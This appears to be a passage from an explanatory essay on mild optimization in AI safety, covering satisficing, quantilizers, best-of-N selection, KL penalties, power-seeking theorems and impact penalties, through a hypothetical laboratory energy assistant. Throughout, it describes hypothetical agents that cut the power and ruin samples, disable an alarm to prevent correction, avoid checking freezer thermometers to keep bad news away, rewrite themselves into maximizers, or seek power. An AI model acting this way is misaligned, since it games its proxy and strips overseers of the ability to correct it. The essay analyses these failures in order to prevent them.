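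Errors in the prior are often milder than errors in a fixed objective, since evidence can correct a probability that is too high or too low. But it can't correct a missing hypothesis, a reversed sign or a false model of people, and an agent with one of these faults may resist the people who try to fix it, as the chess robot did. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* criticizes the approach for needing one component after another to be "right enough". Its author prefers agents that take whichever action they predict a person would rate highest after long consideration, and thinks prediction errors would seldom turn these agents against people. Commenters pointed out that such an agent might hide facts that people would rather not learn.

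## Stopping at good enough

An agent that is unsure of its objective still maximizes expected utility. The economist Herbert Simon questioned maximizing itself, after a puzzle he encountered in Milwaukee in the 1930s. The school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds and argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. Simon (1978) recalls in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what either kind of spending produced.

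In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a simpler rule for agents with limited knowledge and computing ability. The agent has an aspiration level, the lowest payoff it regards as satisfactory. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. In a 1956 sequel, he called this "satisficing".

Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, which would be foolish if the seller had both offers at once. But offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. The rule also saves computation. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player, in the middle of a chess game. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he cut the number of sequences he had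 to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions.

Simon meant this mainly as a description of people, and there is good evidence for it. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, tested a satisficing model on hundreds of millions of moves by experienced chess players and found that it predicted their choices where maximization models failed. Whether satisficing is also a good way to choose depends on the setting. *Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), finds that it usually does worse than optimizing when the agent knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when the agent doesn't.

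In Simon's theory the aspiration level also moves, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. This is sensible for a house seller, but a designer who wants a modest machine should be wary of it, because an assistant that easily finds ways to save 4 points would raise its aspiration level to 6 and then to 20. Simon thought that adjustable aspirations might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimizing, once search costs are included. A designer who wants satisficing for safety therefore has to fix the level.

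### Three rules that share a name

People use "satisficing" for at least three rules, and two of them are forms of maximization.

One is to stop searching when further search isn't worth the effort. Radner, in *Satisficing*, describes an agent that pays a fixed amount to look at each new option and knows how the options' values are distributed. It wants to maximize the best value it finds minus the total cost of looking. Its best policy is to stop at the first option above a certain level, just as Simon's house seller does. Suppose the laboratory's assistant is looking through energy plans whose scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, and each look loses 0.4 points. The best stopping level a is the one at which another look would gain, on average, exactly what it loses:

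$$\frac{(20-a)^2}{40}=0.4$$

This gives a = 16. If a faster computer reduces the loss to 0.1 points per look, the level rises to 18. As the loss per look shrinks, this agent comes closer to taking the best possible plan, so the loss from searching won't make a powerful machine stop at a plan that is merely good enough.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes this agent from a real satisficer by its reason for stopping. Two people in a cafeteria line might take the same meal, one because it is good enough and the other because looking further would not be worth the effort. The second person has to know something about the meals further along. Simon makes the same point about the house seller, who would need to know the probabilities of all later offers to calculate the best acceptance price for each day.

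Another rule is to maximize a utility function with a ceiling. Suppose the assistant gets no extra utility from savings above 4 points. It gains nothing by saving 20 rather than 4, but it still tries to make reaching 4 as likely as possible. If scheduling has a 3% chance of saving nothing and the power cut only a 0.1% chance, scheduling has an expected utility of 3.88 and the power cut 3.996, so the assistant cuts the power. It would also disable the alarm if that made success slightly more likely and had no downside. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants a limited number of paperclips and obsessively counts the ones it has in case it has made a mistake.

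The remaining rule accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, and it is the only one that drops maximization. An agent with a threshold of 9 paperclips could stop once it was 90% sure it had made ten. This rule isn't always the more cautious one. A comment on Armstrong's post points out that it would accept a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, because the expected value is 10, whereas an agent with a ceiling of 9 would reject the gamble and make nine.

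An early draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) lists the expected utility threshold, which the published article leaves out, beside two stricter rules. One requires every possible outcome to reach the threshold, and the other limits the probability of falling below it. The rules give different results when the laboratory's assistant is unsure of the objective and gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the samples matter. With a threshold of 4, the power cut passes on expected utility, which is 10. It fails the rule that every outcome must reach 4, and it fails the probability rule if the assistant may accept at most a 10% chance of falling short. The thermostat and the schedule pass all three tests. If the assistant knows only the proxy, each option has a single certain result, so the three rules agree and the power cut passes them all.

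One could describe a threshold agent as a maximizer by inventing a function that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Jobst Heitzig, who works on non-maximizing agents, replies that any program fits this description. Safety depends on whether the machine found its action by searching for the highest value of some function, and a function constructed afterwards played no part in that search.

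### What the threshold leaves open

Three of the laboratory's options meet a threshold of 4 on the proxy: the thermostat, the schedule and the power cut. The rule doesn't choose among them, so an assistant that takes the first acceptable option lowers the thermostat if it starts at the top of the table and cuts the power if it starts at the bottom. If it picks one of the three at random and the samples matter, the laboratory gets −7 on average, which is much better than the maximizer's −30 but worse than doing nothing.

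Even these odds depend on how the designer divides up the options. If the designer counts eight slightly different ways to cut the power as separate options, then ten options pass, and a random choice among them cuts the power 80% of the time.

Simon had noticed the gap. He wrote that if a chess player can force checkmate in several ways, it is very hard to predict which one the player will choose, because there is no theory to predict which the player will consider first. A house seller is easier to predict because the buyers determine the order in which the seller considers offers. This is a minor limitation for a theory of human choice, but the designer of a powerful machine needs to know what it will do.

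Armstrong came to regard this as the main problem with satisficers. He imagines an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent might just press the button, but it might also turn the universe into cream cheese first, or rewrite itself as a maximizer of something unrelated that happens to involve pressing the button. All of these satisfy the rule. The rule doesn't require the agent to do only the minimum necessary, although people expect this of a satisficer, so a designer who wants that restriction has to define it and add it.

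### Building or becoming a maximizer

Armstrong also objects that a satisficer could pass the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer with the same utility function. If it has a plan that would achieve its goal, it could leave that plan to its new self. A maximizer never makes a choice with lower expected utility than the satisficer would have made, so this should pass too, unless other agents punish maximizers. If the plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be easier than carrying out the plan as a satisficer. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed restrictions, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

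The laboratory's assistant wouldn't even have to change itself. It could work out a heating schedule room by room, or start a standard optimization program and tell it to minimize the bill. The program would cut the power and score 20, which is enough to pass.

The title of Armstrong's post slightly overstates the argument, which shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer and often easy, but not that the satisficer prefers it. How often a satisficer would become a maximizer depends on the order in which it considers its options, which the rule doesn't specify.

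In some cases, though, a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. A commenter describes Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, who enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected result before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as one. She could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it, but then she would already be acting as a maximizer. The problem arises only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9.

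Some agents that fall short of maximizing don't have this incentive, and Armstrong's 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers* discusses them. A comment on the earlier post describes a simple example, an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. A maximizer would make far more than 11, so this agent has a good reason not to become one or build one.

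Such an agent isn't an expected utility maximizer. It would reject both a guaranteed 0 paperclips and a guaranteed 20, but accept a coin toss between them, because the toss has an expected value of 10. An expected utility maximizer can't prefer a gamble to both of its possible outcomes. The upper limit therefore makes too much of the proxy as unacceptable as too little, which a bare threshold can't do.

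### Aspiration-based designs

Heitzig starts from the premise that nobody can specify human welfare well enough for a powerful machine to maximize it safely. He concludes that powerful machines shouldn't maximize anything, and he expects the policy that is best for people to differ from the one that scores highest on any proxy. In the designs he and his colleagues have built, the user gives the agent a range for the expected total of some measure, and the agent looks for any policy whose expected total falls within that range.

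If the laboratory's savings must be between 4 and 6 points, the thermostat and the schedule pass, but cutting the power doesn't, and neither does starting a program that would cut it.

An agent that acts many times usually can't compare every complete plan, because there are too many. It has to pursue the range one step at a time, carrying whatever remains of the target to the next step. Suppose the assistant wants an expected total of 10 points over two nights. It schedules the heating tonight for 6 points, so it needs an average of 4 tomorrow. In the morning it will find out whether tomorrow is a working day or a holiday, which are equally likely. On a working day it could save anything from 0 to 20 points. On a holiday a power cut would save only 10, because most equipment is off anyway.

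A simple method is to aim for the same fraction of the maximum savings in both cases. The maximum averages 15 points, so the assistant aims for 4/15 of each day's maximum, which is 5.33 points on a working day and 2.67 on a holiday. These average 4, as required. No single option saves 5.33 points, but the assistant can reach that on average by scheduling with probability 2/3 and lowering the thermostat with probability 1/3. On a holiday it lowers the thermostat with probability 2/3 and otherwise does nothing. For a target range, it would do the same calculation at both ends.

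The assistant still has to calculate the highest and lowest totals it could reach, which is an optimization problem. However, it uses the results only to set its target, and doesn't carry out the plan that would reach the highest total.

A range for the expected total doesn't rule out drastic actions by itself. The assistant could get an expected saving of 5 by cutting the power with probability 1/4 and doing nothing otherwise. Heitzig and colleagues recognize that unsafe ways of meeting a target may be common, so they use separate safety criteria to choose among the acceptable actions instead of choosing at random. These are especially measures of how much power, resources or control the agent would have at each step. One candidate measure is the number of states the agent could reach. An exact count is usually impractical, so the group has looked for approximations. Heitzig also wants users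 to set the required probability of success well below 100%, since an agent that has to be certain of success would be optimizing again.

This answers Armstrong's complaint that satisficers are undefined, but the agent's behavior now depends heavily on the safety criteria. If the agent picks whichever acceptable action scores best on a measure of safety, it is maximizing that measure, which may be a proxy with errors of its own. The range limits the damage, because the agent can't give up the whole task to improve its safety score. Heitzig and colleagues say that safety may require aspirations, but they don't present them as a complete solution. In April 2024 they were developing non-maximizing versions of standard reinforcement learning algorithms to test in benchmark environments, and they hoped to move on to simulated self-driving cars.

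Some critics think maximizing is the wrong thing to blame. An agent that wants a few trillion paperclips and no more could still come into deadly conflict with people, because people might shut it down before it finished. Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a serious problem, but regards them as a fact of life, since people's goals conflict too. He would have the system refuse tasks that interfere with what other people want, and would have a human jury approve the plans of the most powerful systems. These safeguards seem sensible, but they would help about as much with a maximizer.

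### What a threshold does for the laboratory

Satisficing helps most with the objection that hard optimization magnifies errors. An assistant with a threshold of 4 doesn't automatically choose the option with the highest proxy score, which had the large error. But this only helps if the threshold is low. Schmidtz points out that a satisficer isn't necessarily moderate, since a person might regard nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty as satisfactory. If the laboratory demands a saving of at least 7 points, only the power cut passes.

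The threshold also affects whether the assistant resists correction. With a threshold of 4, it can pass by lowering the thermostat, so it doesn't need to disable the alarm, though the rule doesn't forbid it. With a threshold of 10, it needs the power cut, and the rule allows it to disable the alarm to protect the power cut if doing so loses no more than 10 points. A theorem on power-seeking, originally about maximizers, also applies to satisficers.

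A threshold doesn't correct a wrong objective. The proxy still omits the samples, and the assistant has no reason to protect them or to find out whether they matter. Making the assistant unsure of the objective doesn't reliably fix this, because a satisficer needn't prefer asking and may reject it. Suppose the assistant has the prior of 0.2 and accepts any expected utility of at least 4. After asking, the assistant might settle for the thermostat, which is worth 4, whatever the manager answers. Asking loses 1 point, so an assistant that foresees this expects only 3 from asking, which is below its threshold, and rejects it.

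Requiring the assistant to stay above the threshold from then on would make this worse. Armstrong concluded that an agent under such a rule would blind itself or switch itself off once it had passed the threshold, so that no bad news could lower its expected utility. After a power cut with an expected utility of 10, for example, the assistant would have a reason not to look at the freezer thermometers.

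Simon's work offers an alternative to people who object to a single utility function. He allowed an agent to have a separate aspiration level for each thing it values, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job, and to accept any option that reaches all of them. The laboratory could require a saving of at least 4 points and freezers that stay within a safe temperature range. The thermostat and the schedule would pass and the power cut would fail, and the biologist wouldn't have to say how much money a ruined sample is worth. However, somebody would still have to think to include the freezer temperature as a requirement.

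## Choosing at random from the best of a trusted distribution

A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015 that the agent should choose among the acceptable options at random, favoring those that a trusted source, such as a person, would be likely to choose. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper*, describes this agent, called a quantilizer, as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

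The designer supplies a proxy U, a base distribution γ that gives the probability of each action under the trusted source, and a fraction q. The agent then works as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by their expected utility under the proxy.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, it keeps only as much of that action's probability as fits.
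3. It draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce.

Suppose the laboratory staff who used to manage the energy bill did nothing on 50% of nights, lowered the thermostat on 30%, scheduled the heating and lights on 19%, and cut all the power on 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps all 0.01 of the power cut's probability and takes the remaining 0.09 from scheduling. Dividing both by 0.1 gives a probability of 0.1 for cutting the power and 0.9 for scheduling.

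The quantilizer also solves a problem with picking at random among acceptable options, where listing eight versions of the power cut made a power cut far more likely. With the quantilizer, the eight versions would share the same 1% of nights, so the assistant would still cut the power with probability 0.1.

### The bound on hidden costs

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

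$$Q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

An action that the agent keeps whole has probability γ(a)/q, an action that it keeps in part has less, and an action that it drops has none. Now let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, meaning the amount by which the proxy overstates its true utility. If no hidden cost is negative, we can multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

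The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds for every non-negative cost, so the designer doesn't need to know what the hidden costs are.

If the samples matter, scheduling has a hidden cost of 1 and the power cut has one of 50. The staff's own behavior has an expected hidden cost of 0.19 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.69, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can't exceed 6.9. Its actual figure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. Other values of q give these results:

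| q | Expected proxy score | Expected utility if the samples matter | Expected hidden cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2.54 | 1.85 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 5.08 | 3.70 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | 6.70 | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.90 | 6.90 |
| 0.05 | 8.80 | −2.00 | 10.80 | 13.80 |
| 0.01 | 20.00 | −30.00 | 50.00 | 69.00 |

The bound limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will do better than the people it imitates. If the samples matter, the assistant with q = 0.1 gets 1.5, less than the 1.85 the staff would get by themselves. With q = 0.5 it does twice as well as the staff, mostly because it no longer chooses to do nothing. With q at 0.01 or below, it cuts the power every time, as a maximizer would. Choosing q well therefore requires some idea of how much hidden damage ordinary behavior already does.

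A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so uncertainty about the objective can change its behavior only by changing that ranking. When the probability that the samples matter is 0.2, ranking options by average utility gives the same order as the proxy, so the assistant's behavior doesn't change. Once that probability passes 2/7, scheduling ranks first. Its share of the base distribution is 0.19, which is more than q = 0.1, so the assistant then schedules every time.

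### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no way of choosing actions has higher expected proxy utility than the q-quantilizer while guaranteeing that the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be.

To see why, imagine a cost that falls on a single action. The bound then requires that the agent take this action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Since the cost could fall on any action, the probability of each action a is capped at γ(a)/q. To maximize the expected proxy value, the agent gives the action with the highest proxy value as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, until the probabilities sum to 1. In the laboratory example, the cap is 0.1 for the power cut and 1.9 for scheduling, so the power cut gets probability 0.1 and scheduling gets 0.9.

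### When the proxy understates an action

The bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, which means that the proxy may flatter an action but never undersell it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. Carey writes true performance as the stated reward U plus an unstated reward, which may be positive or negative. The demonstrators needn't be perfect, but the unstated reward of their actions must average at least −k. If the unstated reward of any action is also at most c, where c is at least 0, then a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

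$$E_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

When c = 0, this is Taylor's guarantee. A designer who knows only that k is 0.69 in the laboratory gets the highest guaranteed result, at least 3.7, by choosing q = 0.5.

The last term grows quickly with c. Suppose that nights on which the staff do nothing about energy have an unstated benefit of 10 points, because they use the time to defrost the freezers. This lowers the staff's average hidden cost by 5 points, so the power cut could have a hidden cost of 550 and the average would still be 0.69. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the power cut but drops the idle nights that offset it, so its expected hidden cost is 55.9 rather than 5.9.

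If c has no upper limit, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee. Carey shows that when losses are limited but gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the demonstrators, not from anything in between. When neither is limited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Assuming that unstated reward is limited seems reasonable for a narrow task where the proxy covers most of the benefits. The assumption is harder to defend for a system that runs a company, because much of what people do well there is not in any stated objective.

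### Three experiments

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games, each with a proxy that a learning agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car should reach the top of a hill as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true objective subtracts points for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever.

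| Game | Human demonstrations | What the proxy maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations on their proxy score and training a neural network to imitate the top fraction. The smallest fraction was 0.01, and the reported results cover five random seeds. The quantilizers had better true performance than a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong, since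 imitation was one of the baselines.

The results also don't match the theory. Video Pinball was the only game in which the unstated reward had an upper limit, so the guarantee applied only there, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey points out that the theorems assume access to the base distribution, while the experiments used only samples from it and a network that approximately imitated them. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 games of Hopper but only 4 of Video Pinball.

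### Repeated choices

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The laboratory's freezers show why. Suppose they can stay cold through two nights without power but not three. The staff would cut the power on three given nights in a row with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. An assistant that quantilizes separately each night with q = 0.1 would do so with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Each choice respects the limit of 10, but the sequence is 1,000 times as likely as it was under the staff. Over T choices the multiple can reach (1/q)^T. (If each night's hidden cost depended only on that night's action, the total would still be within 10 times the staff's.)

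The assistant could instead quantilize once over complete plans, so that the limit of 10 applies to the whole sequence. But it would then have much less room to improve on the staff. If it spread the limit evenly over three nights, it could make an action at most about 2.2 times as likely each night. Over thirty nights the figure would be 1.08, so the assistant would imitate the staff very closely.

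Vanessa Kosoy has developed a version for sequential decisions that does better when hidden costs have some structure. Kosoy's setting is a finite Markov decision process, in which the agent moves between a fixed set of states with known probabilities that depend on its actions. Each state may have an unknown penalty, and penalties add up over time. The agent chooses its policy π to have the best guaranteed result against any penalties that would be modest under a trusted reference policy σ. Kosoy proves that this is the same as maximizing

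$$E_\pi[R]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

Here R is the stated reward, Z_π(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s (with later times counting for less), and η is the weight given to the unknown penalty. The agent loses η times the largest factor by which it raises the frequency of any state. "Third night without power" would be a separate state. The assistant that quantilizes every night would reach it about 1,000 times as often as the staff, and so would lose about 1,000η.

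Kosoy also shows that an algorithm can compute such a policy in polynomial time. If later rewards shrink by a constant factor per step, the policy needs to depend only on the current state, although it may still have to choose at random. These results require a list of states detailed enough to include whatever makes a sequence dangerous, so the designer has to know what to keep track of. They also assume that the agent knows how its actions change the state, an assumption Kosoy hoped to relax in later work.

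### The source of the base distribution

A quantilizer is only as trustworthy as its base distribution. If the staff had cut the power on 5% of nights instead of 1%, the assistant with q = 0.1 would do so half the time. If they had never done it, the assistant would never do it either, however high that action scored. MIRI uses this property to answer the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer. If people would hardly ever hand their decision to a maximizer, a quantilizer that imitates them will seldom do so. However, this answer depends on people's habits, and engineers who manage energy use may well run optimization software every day.

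The base distribution also has to be fairly safe, because the limit on a quantilizer's expected loss is a multiple of the base distribution's expected loss. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If an ordinary action already carries a small chance of an enormous loss, a limit of ten times the expected loss may be too high to make the quantilizer safe.

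Nobody can write down a distribution over everything a person might do, but a designer could train a generative model on human behavior and use that. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model that would receive a task and describe how a good person would carry it out. The designer would draw many descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. The post concludes that this gains little, because whatever makes the quantilizer more capable than the model also makes it more dangerous. A rare output might be what a brilliant biologist would write on an unusually good day, or what a deceptive AI would write while pretending to be a biologist, since a language model can imitate either.

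The method also uses a lot of computation. To pick from the top thousandth of the distribution, the designer needs about a thousand samples, which provide only about ten bits of selection. A larger model might achieve more with the same resources. Commenters replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than agents that aren't based on human behavior, not safer than the generative model itself. One of them worried less about filtering than about whether the training distribution was safe. That seems to be the more serious problem, because the proof assumes the base distribution is safe.

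### Best-of-N selection

Developers often use best-of-N selection to get better answers from a language model. They draw N outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which usually comes from a separate reward model trained to predict quality. An output can be selected only if it is among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times its base probability. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same bound.

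The two methods behave very similarly in the laboratory. With N = 10, best-of-N cuts the power with probability 0.096, schedules with probability 0.80, and otherwise nearly always lowers the thermostat. Its expected proxy score is 7.1 and its expected hidden cost is 5.6, compared with 7.4 and 5.9 for the quantilizer. The optimality theorem predicts the quantilizer's slightly higher score.

Research on best-of-N therefore also provides evidence about quantilizers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, ask when drawing more samples makes the selected answer worse. Their analysis ranks the answers to a question by proxy score and considers the average true quality Q(u) at each point u of the ranking, where u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The expected quality of the selected answer is

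$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As N grows, the weight N u^{N−1} moves toward the top of the ranking. At N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1%. A reward model can therefore rank answers well on average and still do badly as a selector, if it is wrong about its favorites. (A quantilizer replaces this weight with 1/q on the top fraction q and zero elsewhere.)

Gui and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. They assume that the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that true quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, drawing more samples keeps helping, because huge errors are so improbable that a very high score still indicates a good answer. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more large errors, quality rises to a plateau. If the tails are heavier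 still, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, so quality eventually falls back to the average of a randomly chosen answer, and the best N is finite.

The result can also be worse than a random choice if the errors are largest for bad answers. The highest scores then tend to go to bad answers with big errors, even when the errors are normally distributed. The laboratory's power cut is an example.

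Declines were uncommon with real reward models. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no curve showed a statistically supported decline. When they were given only the answer, one model's accuracy on the harder set peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by N = 256. The 1% of answers that this model scored highest were 5.4 points more accurate than average when it was given the question, and 3.1 points less accurate when it was not. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have gained or lost the same amounts compared with imitation.

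On public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, Gui and colleagues found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. This qualifies the earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that true performance peaks and then falls under strong optimization. However, the public data had only 32 answers per question. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw in the top fraction δ of the ranking has little effect until N is around 1/δ, and they warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested. In the laboratory, a test with N = 5 would select the power cut only about 5% of the time.

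They suggest using answers of known quality to check the top of the ranking, and limiting N where the top does worse than average. In their tests, this check was about as good as an ordinary measure of ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help. They also describe two alternatives: Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the highest-score rule with a more pessimistic one, and Hsu and colleagues (2026) use the shape of the score distribution to decide how pessimistic to be. All of these methods adjust how hard the system selects, much as a designer does by adjusting q.

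### Penalties for distance from a reference model

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(p(a)/γ(a)) over the actions the new model takes. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best policy is

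$$p(a)=\frac{\gamma(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b\gamma(b)\,e^{U(b)/\beta}}$$

Like a quantilizer, this policy never takes an action that the reference model would never take, and it favors actions with high scores. But it has no fixed limit on how much more likely it can make an action, because it depends on the sizes of the scores and not just their order. With β = 10, the laboratory's assistant cuts the power with probability 0.054. If a faulty meter raises the power cut's proxy score from 20 to 100, that probability rises to 0.994, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still cut the power with probability 0.1.

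The KL penalty fails here because making a rare action certain doesn't move the model very far from the reference. For an action with a base probability of 0.01, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6, so with β = 10 the penalty is 46 points. An error of 80 points in the proxy outweighs it. A larger β would prevent this failure, but the designer would have to know how large the proxy's errors can be. Best-of-N is safer in this respect because it also uses only the proxy's ranking of actions.

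Carey makes a related criticism of methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations. When actions are continuous, each exact action has a base probability of zero. Always choosing one of them makes it infinitely more likely than it was, so these methods can have unlimited losses. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random.

### Power-seeking without maximization

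Omohundro argued that agents that maximize would tend to resist shutdown and gather resources. In 2021, Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument for simple environments that the agent can fully observe, showing that most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent alive and its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this result to many agents that don't maximize.

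Their simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in six ways. A maximizer goes right in four of them and left in two, because two of the three endings are on the right. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 goes right in the two cases where death is worth 0, and is equally likely to go either way in the other four.

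The general theorem concerns rules that are "retargetable", meaning that a designer can change what the agent does by changing its utility function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Suppose that whenever a utility function leads the rule to favor A, there are n ways to rearrange the utilities among the outcomes so that the rule favors B instead, and the rearranged functions are all different. Then, among all the rearrangements of any utility function, at least n times as many lead the rule to favor B as lead it to favor A. The proof matches each function that leads the rule to favor A with n others that lead it to favor B.

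Power matters here because an agent with more power can reach more outcomes. If shutting down leads to one outcome (A) and continuing to run allows any of four others (B), then B contains four copies of A. At least four times as many arrangements of utilities then favor continuing to run as favor shutting down. This holds for every decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, even minimizing utility. Turner and Tadepalli list satisficing, best-of-N with uniform draws, and quantilizing from a uniform base distribution among the rules their theorem covers.

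The theorem counts rearrangements of the utility function but doesn't estimate how likely designers are to choose each one. Designers don't choose objectives at random, and a careful designer might choose one that favors shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power. They also don't see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and are only partly visible to the agent. The theorem mainly implies that weaker optimization isn't enough to answer the objection about resisting correction. A designer who replaces a maximizer with a satisficer still has to explain why the satisficer would choose one of the few outcomes in which people remain in control.

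Whether the theorem applies to quantilizers depends heavily on the base distribution being uniform. Taylor's proposal uses a distribution that people would trust, which would hardly ever be uniform. Suppose that in the Pac-Man game the base distribution gives the ghost probability 0.98 and each fruit 0.01. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses each fruit with probability at most 0.1, so it chooses the ghost with probability at least 0.8 under every utility function. Rearranging the utilities can't make it favor survival, so the theorem doesn't apply.

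Suppose the assistant can combine each of its four options with leaving the laboratory's alarm on or disabling it. With a uniform base distribution, each of the eight combinations has a probability of 0.125, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always takes the one with the highest score. If disabling the alarm loses fewer than 14 points, the assistant disables it and cuts the power. If the base distribution instead comes from staff who disable the alarm on one night in 10,000, the assistant disables it on at most one night in 1,000.

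This protection weakens with repetition. If the assistant has a 1/1,000 chance of disabling the alarm each night, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 nights, compared with about 10% for the staff. A base distribution that imitates people will also include some of the behavior that Omohundro worried about, because people earn money, keep their options open and resist being dismissed.

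## Subtracting a penalty for impact

Satisficers and quantilizers are safer than maximizers when they pass over the option with the highest score. An impact penalty leaves the maximizer in place and changes the score instead. The agent takes the action a with the highest

$$U(a)-\lambda\,I(a)$$

Here U is the proxy, I(a) measures how much the action a changes the world, and λ is the weight the designer gives to such changes. The agent searches just as hard as before, but drastic actions score lower.

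Suppose the laboratory's designer gives the four options impacts of 0, 0.5, 1 and 10. The penalized scores are then:

| Option | Proxy | Impact | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Lower the thermostat | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | **1.5** | −0.5 |
| Schedule heating and lights | 6 | 1 | 5 | **4** | 1 | −3 |
| Cut all power at night | 20 | 10 | **10** | 0 | −30 | −70 |

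The assistant cuts the power if λ is below 14/9, or about 1.56. It schedules the heating and lights if λ is between 14/9 and 4, lowers the thermostat if λ is between 4 and 8, and does nothing if λ is above 8. The proxy still has no term for the samples. But this result depends on the power cut having an impact of 10, which so far is only an assumption.

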